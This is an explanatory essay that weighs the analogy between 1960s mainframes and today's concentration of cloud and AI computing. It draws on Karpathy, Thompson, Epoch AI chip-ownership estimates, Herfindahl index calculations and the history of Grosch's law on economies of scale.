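# How well the history of mainframes explains the concentration of cloud computing and AI

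## What the comparison claims

Hosted AI runs on a company's machines, and people use it over a network. Because those machines are few, large and expensive, many writers compare the present with the mainframe era, roughly the 1950s to the 1980s. In that era, an organisation did its computing on a big central machine, usually an IBM, and people brought their work to it or reached it through a terminal. Before the AI boom, writers had already applied the comparison to cloud computing, in which companies rent out the capacity of their data centres over the internet.

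Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, gave a clear recent version of the comparison in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator on 17 June 2025. He put large language models in a "1960s-ish era". He argued that the models are so expensive to run that they have to run in large data centres, and everyone else uses a thin client, a device that does little more than send text to a distant machine and show the reply. Nobody makes full use of such a machine, so it makes sense for many people to share it. In his view, the personal computing revolution has not happened yet because owning the machine is not economical. Karpathy did see a possible beginning in the Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer. When a model answers only one person at a time, its speed is limited by how fast the computer can read the model out of memory, and a desktop machine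 can handle that better than its processing speed would suggest.

In the same talk, Karpathy also compared AI companies to electricity utilities, because they spend heavily up front and then sell a metered supply, and to chip factories, because they guard costly research. He settled on operating systems as the closest match, with a few closed products and an open alternative in the position of Linux. The choice of comparison matters for any forecast, because electricity generation stayed largely central and computing did not. He also said that AI has spread in a different order from early computers, which armies used for work such as ballistics long before households had them. Ordinary people were the first to take up language models, asking questions such as how to boil an egg, while governments and companies lagged behind.

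### Terms and dates

A mainframe is a large general-purpose computer that an organisation bought or rented and ran on its own premises. Early mainframes had no terminals. People submitted jobs on punched cards and waited while the machine ran them in batches. Time-sharing let many people use one distant computer at once over telephone lines and pay for what they used.

The modern cloud is closer to time-sharing than to the typical mainframe. The standard definition, from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), is "on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable computing resources", which customers can obtain and release with little effort. *Cloud Revolution* (Gurung and Rashid, 2025) begins its history of the cloud with early ideas about sharing machines and selling computing as a utility. The largest data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon,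 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

AI data centres do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's parameters, also called weights, over weeks or months. In inference, the finished model runs to answer requests. The industry calls the processing capacity for both "compute". On a 1960s mainframe, a "batch" was a queue of jobs that ran one after another, but in AI inference it is a group of users' requests that the chips process together.

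An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. An open-weight model running on its user's own machine is AI's closest equivalent to a personal computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of open-weight models. Most such models do not count as open source because their developers keep the training code and data private. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) centres on this asymmetry.

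The main dates are these:

- 1964: On 7 April IBM launches System/360, six processor models in one compatible family. According to IBM, this was the first time that software written for one machine could run on any other in the line.
- 1970s: Terminals with a keyboard and screen spread, and makers of smaller "minicomputers", such as DEC and Data General, challenge IBM.
- 1980s: The personal computer becomes the dominant form of computing.
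- 1990s: Sun Microsystems promotes a "network computer", a stripped-down machine that fetches its programs from a central server, and buyers stay with PCs. Late in the decade fibre-optic cables begin to make connection cheap.
- 2003 to 2006: New software and new processors make it practical to divide an ordinary server into many virtual machines, and Amazon starts to rent such machines out.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and hosted AI reaches the general public.

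Virtual machines connect the first of these dates to the last. A virtual machine, the basic unit that cloud providers sell, is a software imitation of a computer, and many can share one physical server. Ward and Barker (2013), in *A Cloud Computing Survey*, trace the technique to an IBM mainframe operating system and find that it stayed on mainframes until the late 1990s.

### Description, cause and forecast

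People who say that AI is back in the 1960s may be claiming any or all of the following:

1. Description: computing is once again central, and people reach it from a distance.
2. Cause: the forces that gathered computing around IBM are gathering it again now.
3. Forecast: what happened after the mainframe will happen after hosted AI.

A person can accept the comparison's description and still reject its other claims. People who use the comparison disagree mostly about the forecast, and much of that disagreement comes from unstated differences about the cause.

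The description is accurate in many respects. The technology analyst Ben Thompson observed in Stratechery's *Thin Is In* (February 2026) that most people use AI through a text box and a submit button. All the computation happens in a data centre, and the answer is about as good on the cheapest Android phone as on an expensive PC. A mainframe terminal worked in much the same way, except that its user had to know a fixed set of commands. Rudolf Winestock had already compared the physical facilities in *The Eternal Mainframe* (2013). Like the first computer rooms, the server farm Winestock describes has rows of metal racks, duplicate processors and disks, extra ventilation, and a room that only the operations staff may enter.

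Ward and Barker, writing in the same year as Winestock, were more careful about the limits of the comparison. They agreed that cheap phones and laptops had replaced terminals, and they saw a similar danger of lock-in, since a customer who depends on one provider's services finds it hard to move to another. But the cloud had no single firm in IBM's position, and its customers bought no hardware. Mainframe users also owned their machines, so there was no question about who owned the data on them, whereas cloud customers had to rely on a provider's terms of service.

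That last difference changes what "central" means. A mainframe was central to one organisation and stood on its premises. There were many mainframes. IBM took more than 1,000 orders for System/360 in the first month alone. A cloud data centre is central to thousands of organisations that have no say in running it. *What's Software 3.0?* (Hugging Face, 2025), a summary of Karpathy's talk, describes everyone connecting to computing power "we don't own". That was also true for the individual at a 1960s terminal, but often not for the company that employed them. Time-sharing, in which customers used somebody else's machine, fits hosted AI better, and it is what Karpathy actually described.

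Karpathy gives one reason for the concentration, which is that people share the machines because they are expensive. Thompson gives three. First, while computing power falls short of what people want, work goes to the large data centres that have the best of it. Second, larger models and longer context (the text that a model can take into account at once) give better results, so work also goes to wherever there is most memory. Third, the equipment costs so much that it is far cheaper to spread the expense over millions of users who keep it busy. A manager of a 1960s time-sharing service would have recognised the third reason, but the first two depend on how AI models behave at present.

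Expense cannot be the whole cause, though, because the cloud grew up when computers were cheap and nearly everyone had one. Winestock, writing before the AI boom, argues that people chose to move their work to distant servers. Few of them enjoyed maintaining a computer, and their data was more useful on a shared server, where colleagues could edit documents and friends could see photographs. Open standards and free software, which had helped people escape from IBM, then made it cheap for web companies to build their own mainframes. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Understanding the Causes of the Reverse Personal Computing Revolution* explains the shift by the price of computing relative to the price of connecting.

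These explanations lead to different predictions. If AI stays in data centres because of expense, cheaper chips will eventually allow it to run elsewhere, but they may change little if it stays there for convenience and shared data.

### Dispersal or endpoint

Karpathy's forecast of a personal computing revolution in AI rests mostly on his saying that it has not happened "yet". He did not say when it would come, and he told the students that some of them might invent it. Others have made the forecast more firmly. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, argues that technologies that start out centralised often spread outwards, and points to phones and laptops with built-in AI processors and to small models that keep improving. Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, bases the same forecast on energy efficiency, arguing that computing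 per watt rose for decades until a laptop could match a mainframe, and that local AI models are now on a similar curve.

Thompson had drawn a different conclusion from the same history in 2020, in Stratechery's *The End of the Beginning*. He ordered the eras by how easily people could get to a computer. Mainframe users had to go to a particular room and wait their turn. PC users didn't have to wait, but they had to be at a desk, and on the office network to reach the company's data. The cloud made data and programs available anywhere, and the smartphone gave people a device to use them anywhere, so computing became continuous. In his view, the PC and the office server were an intermediate stage in a progression that is now complete, so another shift that unseats Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google is not inevitable. Thompson suggested that these companies might be the General Motors, Ford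 and Chrysler of this century, and noted that Americans founded 233 car companies in the first decade of the twentieth century and none in the 1980s.

The essay also quotes at length an opposing view from Benedict Evans, another technology analyst. Evans had pointed out that IBM and Microsoft each dominated for about 20 years. Each then lost its position because something that met the same need in a different way made its product less important, not because a rival made a better copy. He thought it unwise to assume that this would never happen again. Thompson did not dispute these facts, but replied that the shifts were steps in a single process that could finish.

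Later events give some support to each of them. Thompson had looked for the next shift in augmented reality, wearable devices and voice, all of which he saw as extensions of the phone. Instead the shift was generative AI, which brought new companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to the front. But the Oxford Internet Institute observes that the leading AI laboratories have ties to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the cloud. By February 2026 Thompson thought that AI had made thin clients dominant. He doubted that local models would compete soon, because they need a lot of memory and memory was scarce, and he expected habits formed in the meantime to be hard to undo. In an October note headed "Thin and Thick", he reported that Meta had released an open model and was working with Apple so that people could run it on their own devices, which few had expected.

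Other accounts give the history a different shape from these two. Allen (2026), in *AI bill shock*, a note for the consultancy Analysys Mason, describes a swing from the central mainframe through the minicomputer to the local PC, and then part of the way back with the cloud. Winestock thought computing would eventually settle, because the only natural kinds of computer were the mainframe and the small processor inside a gadget. In his view, the PC had flourished because the computer and telephone industries were immature. The failure of Sun's network computer is a reason to be cautious about relying on that view. The product also rested on a forecast that central servers would win, and by Thompson's own account it failed because PC prices fell too fast and Windows was already everywhere.

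"Dispersal" can refer to machines or to market power. The PC spread computing over millions of desks, but for two decades it also made Microsoft the most powerful company in the industry. Ahn expects a similar split in AI, with phones and laptops doing the everyday work while the most advanced models still come from central data centres. If he is right, inference will spread to users' own devices, but a few companies may go on doing most of the training.

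### When a likeness supports a forecast

Computing has decentralised once and then mostly recentralised. That record is too short to support a prediction on its own, and Evans's two examples of dominant companies that declined are not much better. An analogy supports a prediction only as far as the causes match. IBM's decline is a reason to expect a similar result in AI only if a cause that broke up mainframe computing is acting on AI with similar strength, and nothing new pushes the other way.

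Each cause of concentration needs checking separately: whether larger machines compute more cheaply, what it costs to reach a distant machine, how fast the fixed costs of competing rise, how hard it is for customers to leave, and how newcomers enter the market. These causes can have opposite effects, since cheap connections could make AI more centralised while better small models make it less so.

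Tunguz's energy argument is a good test of the comparison. For decades the computing done per watt doubled about every year and a half, but Tunguz reports that the graphics chips used for AI double their efficiency only every 2.7 years or so. Between 2023 and 2025 better chips made local AI about 1.7 times as efficient, compared with roughly 2.5 times at the older pace. So the cause that put a mainframe's power into a laptop is still present, but weaker. Overall efficiency still rose 5.3 times over those two years, because the models themselves improved by a factor of 3.1. The forecast of dispersal may turn out right, but mainly because of better models, and the move from mainframe to PC has no obvious counterpart to them.

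## How concentrated computing was and is

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued IBM as a monopolist, citing its share of the market. *Timesharing*, a chapter of the online History of Computer Communications, gives the main figures from the case. IBM had between 69% and 80% of computer sales in every year from 1961 to 1967. In 1967 it had 74%, worth $2.3 billion, and its nearest rival had about 5%, worth $165 million.

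Prosecutors have reason to define a market so that the defendant looks large, and this definition covered only general-purpose digital computers. But other estimates from the period were similar. A late-1960s article among the Council of Europe's online documents put IBM's share of American computer manufacturing at about 70%. Time put its share of the US hardware market at 68% and reported a forecast that this might fall to 60% by 1975.

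IBM had many competitors, all with small market shares. In the mid-1960s Time magazine counted 21 American computer makers, with 250 models on sale at prices from $8,800 to $4.3 million. By 1969 seven companies were still competing with IBM in mainframes: General Electric (GE), RCA, Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, National Cash Register and Univac. People in the industry called them the Seven Dwarfs. None had more than 5% of the market or expected to overtake IBM. Each hoped to reach about 10%, which would have made it a secure number two.

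### Thousands of separate machine rooms

IBM made most of the computers, but its customers ran them. The United States had 35,000 computers in operation in 1967 (History of Information, *35,000 Computers Are Operational in the United States*). Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, treated every computer as a plant producing computing services, whether a firm kept the machine for itself or sold time on it. By that definition, the country had tens of thousands of plants at the end of 1968. Selwyn's data covered nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms and 1,039 federal government installations, some with several machines each. Most of the country's computers were fairly small.

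Selwyn also listed the reasons firms wanted their own computers. Managers wanted to control the computer and have it available whenever they needed it. They worried about the security of their data if they shared a computer with other firms, some of which might be competitors, and owning one brought some prestige. The computer was a small part of a company's total costs, and a single application might pay for it, so few managers cared much about saving money by sharing.

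Some companies sold computing as a service. About 800 service bureaus, which ran other firms' work for a fee, took in $650 million in 1966. The time-sharing market was much smaller. *Business Week* put it at $20 million in 1968, less than 1% of what IBM had earned from computers in 1967. In 1969 GE's managers believed that GE had 40% of the market, counting the mainframes it leased to other time-sharing operators.

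The manufacture of computers in the 1960s was therefore highly concentrated, but their operation was not. Ownership was somewhere in between, because IBM remained the legal owner of the great many mainframes that it rented to customers and did not operate itself. Market share alone does not show how much power this gave IBM.

### Who owns the AI chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. It estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI has also given looser figures, a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds. Both versions show a rise of seven or eight points, but the share itself is less certain.

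The estimates are in H100-equivalents. To convert a chip, Epoch's researchers divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million.

Google was the largest owner, with around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those were TPUs, which Google designs itself. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for other companies: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world's total, and their share had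 been falling.

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides the chips among owners. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's statements that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It uses analysts' estimates to split revenue between those customers, with Microsoft at about 21%, and checks the split against capital spending. It then adds 3% to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts because large buyers get discounts. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's in-house chips to Amazon.

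The method works better for companies that disclose more. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, has published its chip counts and power capacity, from which Epoch estimates about 852,000 H100-equivalents. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, Epoch uses the capacity of two data centres in Memphis and estimates about 550,000.

There are several gaps, and they pull in different directions:

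- **Unknown owners.** About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners for whom there is no full breakdown. Many are small AI cloud companies, and others are national projects outside the US.
- **Smuggling.** Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Official sales of Nvidia chips to China since 2022 come to only about 400,000, so the true Chinese share may be well above 5%.
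- **Timing.** Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The chips may not be running until weeks or months later.
- **The unit.** Peak speed leaves out memory and software, so an H100-equivalent of one chip may do more useful work than an H100-equivalent of another.
- **Ownership.** Epoch AI assigns ownership informally. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and others serve as collateral for loans.

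None of these gaps is large enough to overturn the finding that five companies own most of the world's AI compute. The upward trend in their share is less certain. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported that other customers had led its growth, and the five had slipped to slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. A pause or a small reversal in 2026 would not be surprising.

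### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. They rent from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and others. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories get only some of them. A list of chip users therefore looks quite different from a list of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates chip use by five developers in December 2025, including research, training and inference.

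| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The top two could easily be in the opposite order. OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the leading four because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts those gigawatts into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies on an OpenAI memo to its own investors that put Anthropic at 1.4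 gigawatts. Its range is wider because a rival's estimate is weaker evidence. For Google and Meta, it is hard to work out how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier models rather than ordinary business.

Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only the largest US developers, so the Chinese laboratories are missing.

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argued that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. The September medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. But some of the chips sold were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five had 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five had 51%, so the claim would be narrowly wrong. Three months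 or less looks more likely, since CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

Much of the remaining compute goes to work that few people consider frontier AI. Google and Meta use large models to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay to use its Gemini models. Smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and makers of image, biology and robotics systems use some of the rest.

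The leading users' computing power has been growing faster than the world total. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch's article calculates that if two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. This is not a forecast, and the growth rates would have to hold for far longer than they have so far. Spending does seem to be pushing toward greater concentration, however. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so xAI's owner, SpaceX, now both competes with Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

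### Who sells cloud services

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives data from the market analysts Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time, with 3% and 2% respectively. CoreWeave and Salesforce also had 2% each, and IBM was in a group of companies with about 1% each.

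The combined market share of the three leaders has been stable. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), it was 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% in the same quarter of 2024 and 63% in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was back to 61%. Over that last year, Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. The market grew by 55% to $168 billion, so Amazon's cloud sales rose by 39% even though its share fell.

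These figures measure who gets paid, not who owns the machines. Anthropic is in the ranking although it rents most of its chips, and Meta, one of the largest owners, is absent because it has not been in the business of renting out computers. The cloud is also only part of computing. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* quotes an estimate from the research firm Omdia that the cloud ran 36% of all workloads in 2025, the same share as companies' own premises. Still, company premises' share of data-centre capacity has fallen from 56% in 2018 to 32%, while hyperscalers have 48%, according to Synergy's figures in Network World.

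### Who designs and makes the chips

In the 1960s a customer bought a whole computer from one manufacturer, while an AI data centre today depends on one company to design the chips and usually on another to make them.

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. By the end of 2025 it had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100s, about 65% of the world total. Google's TPUs make up nearly 20%. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but each does about two-thirds as many operations as an H100, so they make up less than 5%. AMD, Huawei and a few others share the rest.

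Nvidia's position is stronger than its 65% share suggests. Until recently, Google and Amazon rented out time on their own chips but did not sell them. Without those chips, Nvidia's share is roughly 85%. It is higher still among researchers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that about 91% of the chips mentioned in AI papers are Nvidia's. That figure reflects academic habits more than the large data centres, which use TPUs heavily.

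AI chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Huawei is the main exception in the ownership data, and Epoch assigns all of its chips to Chinese customers. Those customers own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia chips provide part of that, so TSMC must have made the chips behind around 95% or more of the total.

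### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal-sized firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same score, which is easier to picture.

IBM's 74% market share in 1967 adds 5,476 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. The nearest rival's 5% adds 25, and the other 21% of the market adds at most about 100, because no other firm had more than 5%. The index was therefore between about 5,500 and 5,600, equivalent to fewer than two firms of equal size. A merger of two of the Dwarfs, such as that of GE's and Honeywell's computer businesses in 1970, could raise the index by no more than 50.

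AI compute is about as concentrated as it would be if seven to eight firms of equal size owned all of it. The five hyperscalers hold about 25%, 17.5%, 12.5%, 11% and 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, and the squares of those shares sum to about 1,240. CoreWeave and xAI add roughly 25 to that sum. The remaining 22% or so would add less than 100, even if all Chinese owners counted as one firm and the other unknown owners were each as big as CoreWeave. The total is between about 1,265 and 1,360.

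The same calculation gives very different answers for the other layers:

| What is counted | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer makers, 1967 | IBM, 74% | 5,500–5,600 | 1.8 |
| Computer operators, US, 1967 | Probably the federal government | Around 100 or less | 100 or more |
| AI chip manufacturers, end of 2025 | TSMC, about 95% | About 9,000 | 1.1 |
| AI chip designers, end of 2025 | Nvidia, 65% | 4,600–4,750 | 2.1 |
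| AI chip owners, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 1,265–1,360 | 7–8 |
| Cloud sellers, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon, 26% | About 1,360 | 7 |
| AI chip users, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 11% | 325–970 | 10–31 |
| The five frontier developers alone | OpenAI, 28% | About 2,220 | 4.5 |

Nobody has published shares for the operators of 1967, but even if the federal government had run a tenth of all computers, it would have contributed only 100 points, and the private firms almost nothing. For users, 325 is the sum for the five developers in Epoch's estimates, with 16 million chips running. The upper figure of 970 assumes that the remaining compute belongs to users each as big as OpenAI, which almost certainly overstates concentration.

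The last two rows use the same five companies and the same chips, but the score rises from under 1,000 to about 2,220 when the market includes only the five developers instead of everybody who uses AI chips. Both definitions are defensible, because a business that wants AI to sort invoices has many possible suppliers, while one that needs the most capable model has a handful. If two developers of equal size held 80% of all compute, as in the illustration, they alone would contribute 3,200 to the score.

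IBM's share is of each year's sales, while the chip figures cover everything sold since 2022. This makes little difference, because IBM's share stayed between 69% and 80% for seven consecutive years, so its share of all the computers sold over those years must be in the same range.

The closest match to IBM is therefore Nvidia, though it seldom comes up in comparisons with mainframes. The chips it designs supply about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and most of its rivals are far behind, so it holds nearly the position that IBM held among computer makers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are less dominant because each faces at least two competitors of comparable size, and even the leader's share of the cloud is about a third of IBM's share of computer sales.

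Comparing AI to mainframes understates how much more concentrated the ownership and operation of computers have become. When people complained about IBM in 1967, tens of thousands of computers in their country sat in the offices of the organisations that used them. Five companies now own 71% of AI compute, and most of those who use it have no machine room.

The index also treats every layer as a separate market, so it doesn't show when one company operates in several. Google is the clearest case. It designs nearly 20% of AI compute, owns a quarter of it, takes 16% of cloud revenue and runs one of the two developers with the most chips. None of those shares comes near 74%, but among present-day companies, Google's reach across the industry looks most like IBM's. IBM designed, built and leased its machines, wrote their software and ran time-sharing centres.

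## Whether bigger machines compute more cheaply

In the mainframe era, the usual economic case for sharing a large computer was that it did each calculation more cheaply than a small one could. Herbert Grosch, an early computing specialist, wrote in a 1953 paper that a computer had to be a hundred times as fast to do a calculation at a tenth of the cost. This rule became known as Grosch's law. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* reproduces the passage, in which Grosch compared a desk calculator, at four cents a multiplication, with a big machine that did 25 for a cent.

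The relation between a computer's cost C and its speed S can be written as C = k × S^a, where k is a constant that depends on the technology of the day. Large machines are cheaper per calculation whenever a is below 1, and Grosch's law sets a at 0.5, so speed rises as the square of cost. If a machine renting for $10,000 a month does 50,000 operations a second, then by the law a $20,000 machine does 200,000, at half the cost per operation. Four firms that each rent the small machine pay $40,000 a month in total, but they would pay $20,000 if they shared the large one. The formula has no upper limit on machine size, so if reaching a distant computer cost nothing, one enormous machine should do everybody's work.

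The law was based on little evidence at first. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, written about 25 years after the paper, Grosch recalled plotting the line on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950. The points included log tables, punched-card machines and a few one-off computers whose prices were guesses. Grosch admitted that the line fitted later machines partly because manufacturers used it to set their prices, which made it a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

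That admission affects every later test, because researchers had data on prices and almost none on what computers cost to make. A customer saved money on a large machine whether the saving came from IBM's engineering or its price list, but a saving that came from the price list would last only as long as IBM could hold its prices.

### Testing the law

Kenneth Knight made the first large test of Grosch's law, which predicts that speed rises as the square of cost. Knight used data on 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967, reduced about 30 characteristics of each machine to one speed for scientific work and one for commercial work, and compared these with the seconds of machine time that a dollar would rent. For computers of 1950 to 1961, speed rose as cost to the power 1.92 for scientific work and 2.18 for commercial work, which looks like strong confirmation. For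 the later group, the powers were 2.5 and 3.1. At a power of 3, twice the rent buys eight times the work, so large machines were an even better bargain than Grosch had claimed.

The close match to 2 was partly luck. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* refitted the data and got 2.38 for commercial work in the earlier period, but 3.56 for scientific work, and could not explain the difference. Knight never said where the rental prices came from, and he used a single slope for all years, although individual years are not close to Grosch's law. In both analyses, large machines gave more computing per dollar, but the estimates of how much more differ widely.

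Selwyn's MIT thesis, finished in 1969, looked for economies of scale in the computers that firms chose. It used economist George Stigler's survivor technique, which assumes that if plants of a certain size lose market share over time, that size must be inefficient. Computers were changing too fast for comparisons over time, so Selwyn compared 119 manufacturing industries at one point in time. With constant returns to scale, industries with establishments twice as large should have had computers twice as powerful. The difference would be smaller if large machines were cheaper per calculation, because small firms would then have bought more computing power than they needed. Selwyn found that doubling the average size of an establishment went with a rise of only about 35% in average computer power, as would be expected if large machines were cheaper per calculation.

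This result depends on the assumption that a firm's need for computing grows in proportion to its size. If large firms needed proportionally less, Selwyn would have found much the same pattern without any economies of scale. Industry structure also explained only about 40% of the variation in computer size.

Running costs strengthened the case for large machines. Across the federal installations in Selwyn's data, total operating expenses rose in proportion to rent raised to the power 0.77, so a machine with twice the rent cost about 1.7 times as much to run. If it also did four times the work, as Grosch's law predicts, its full cost per calculation was a little over 40% of the smaller machine's. Selwyn fitted this curve to the averages of eight size classes, so it doesn't show how much individual installations varied.

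Selwyn found no sign that even the largest computer on sale had reached the most efficient size. But sharing a large computer added costs, including extra hardware, telephone lines and software that might cost $6 million to write for one system. Selwyn concluded that a public computer utility made sense only if these costs were less than the savings from the larger machine.

Later tests supported the law less and less. *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems* (1979) called single measures of this kind too oversimplified to mean anything. It found a stable, predictable market for large general-purpose computers and an unstable one for small business systems. *Grosch's law re-revisited* (Ein-Dor, 1985) sorted computers into groups by size and power, and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A buyer set on a mainframe could still expect more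 for the money from a larger one, but had no reason to assume that a mainframe was a better buy than a minicomputer.

*Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986) went further, finding that the slopes differed between classes and that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. IBM compatibility also helped explain prices, so customers were paying for something besides speed. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, found no economies of scale. Twice the money bought twice the computing, so the price of hardware was no longer a reason to centralise.

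In *Grosch's Law* (1988), a letter to the journal that had published both Ein-Dor and Mendelson, an economist objected that Mendelson had assumed constant returns in the model, so finding them was a tautology. The objection is partly fair. A simulation that assumes constant returns can show that a statistical method finds economies of scale where none exist, but it cannot show that real returns were constant.

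Such false findings are a risk with these data, because random error in measuring speed flattens the fitted relation between cost and speed, making large machines look like better value than they are. Sorting computers into narrow groups makes this worse, because error then accounts for more of the variation in speed within each group. Shape of Code concludes that public data from after Knight's period are too sparse to settle the matter. The safest conclusion is that large machines were cheaper per calculation in the 1950s and 1960s, and that by the mid-1980s any such advantage held only between similar machines.

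### Why microprocessors broke the pattern

A microprocessor puts a computer's whole central processor on one chip. Designing the chip costs the same whether its maker sells a thousand or ten million, so the savings come from making more copies, not bigger computers. Mainframe makers sold processors in the thousands, so they had to recover their design costs from far fewer buyers.

Small firms could also get the volume savings. Bell (1984), a former chief designer at DEC, wrote that early minicomputer makers had to work on everything from logic circuits to system software. By the late 1970s a new company could buy nearly all the parts and concentrate on assembling them. Bell reported that the new microprocessors matched traditional processors "at a small fraction of the cost".

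By the end of the decade, buyers were choosing between desktop machines that cost thousands of dollars and mainframes of essentially the same speed that cost millions, according to Markoff (1989) in a New York Times report, *In an Age When Tiny Is All, Big Computers Are Hurting*. Bell told Markoff that mainframes were gaining 14% in speed a year and the newest microprocessors as much as 70%. At those rates, the speed of microprocessors relative to mainframes would grow about sevenfold in five years.

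Grosch replied that a small machine's cheap, fast processor soon runs out of data to work on, and that the system becomes expensive again once the buyer adds disks, memory, printers and software. He was partly right. Mainframes were still better at moving large amounts of data in 1989, although at least five start-ups were designing cheaper machines to do it.

Data centres now consist of thousands of similar microprocessor-based servers, and the last server adds about as much computing as the first. A cloud provider therefore gains little or nothing from Grosch's law, and its economies of scale must come from other sources.

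### Savings in a modern data centre

One source of savings from scale is pooled demand. Suppose a customer needs ten servers on average, with a standard deviation of ten, and a safe capacity is the average plus two standard deviations. Alone, the customer needs 30 servers and keeps a third of them busy on average. A hundred such customers need 1,000 servers on average. If their needs vary independently, many of the ups and downs cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only 100. They can share 1,200 servers and keep 83% busy. With 10,000 customers, they can keep 98% busy, so most of the gain comes from pooling the first hundred. Real customers gain less because many are busy during the same office hours.

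Bulk purchase is another source of savings. Shape of Code lists it and the spreading of fixed costs as the main economies of today's large systems. The discount for volume alone seems modest, and Epoch AI allows 3% to 6% for it. Committing to capacity brings a larger discount. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) puts the price of reserved or spare cloud capacity at 0.3 to 0.7 of the list price. Reserving capacity is safe for a company with large, steady demand but not for one with little work.

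Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, at least at today's chip prices. Yuan and Long estimate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) that a server with eight H100s costs $350,000, or about $21 an hour over two years of continuous use. Electricity accounts for $1 of that, so free power would save a provider about 5%. Their figure leaves out staff. An engineer who costs an employer $180,000 a year adds about $20 an hour to the cost of running a single server, but only 20 cents an hour per server if there are a hundred.

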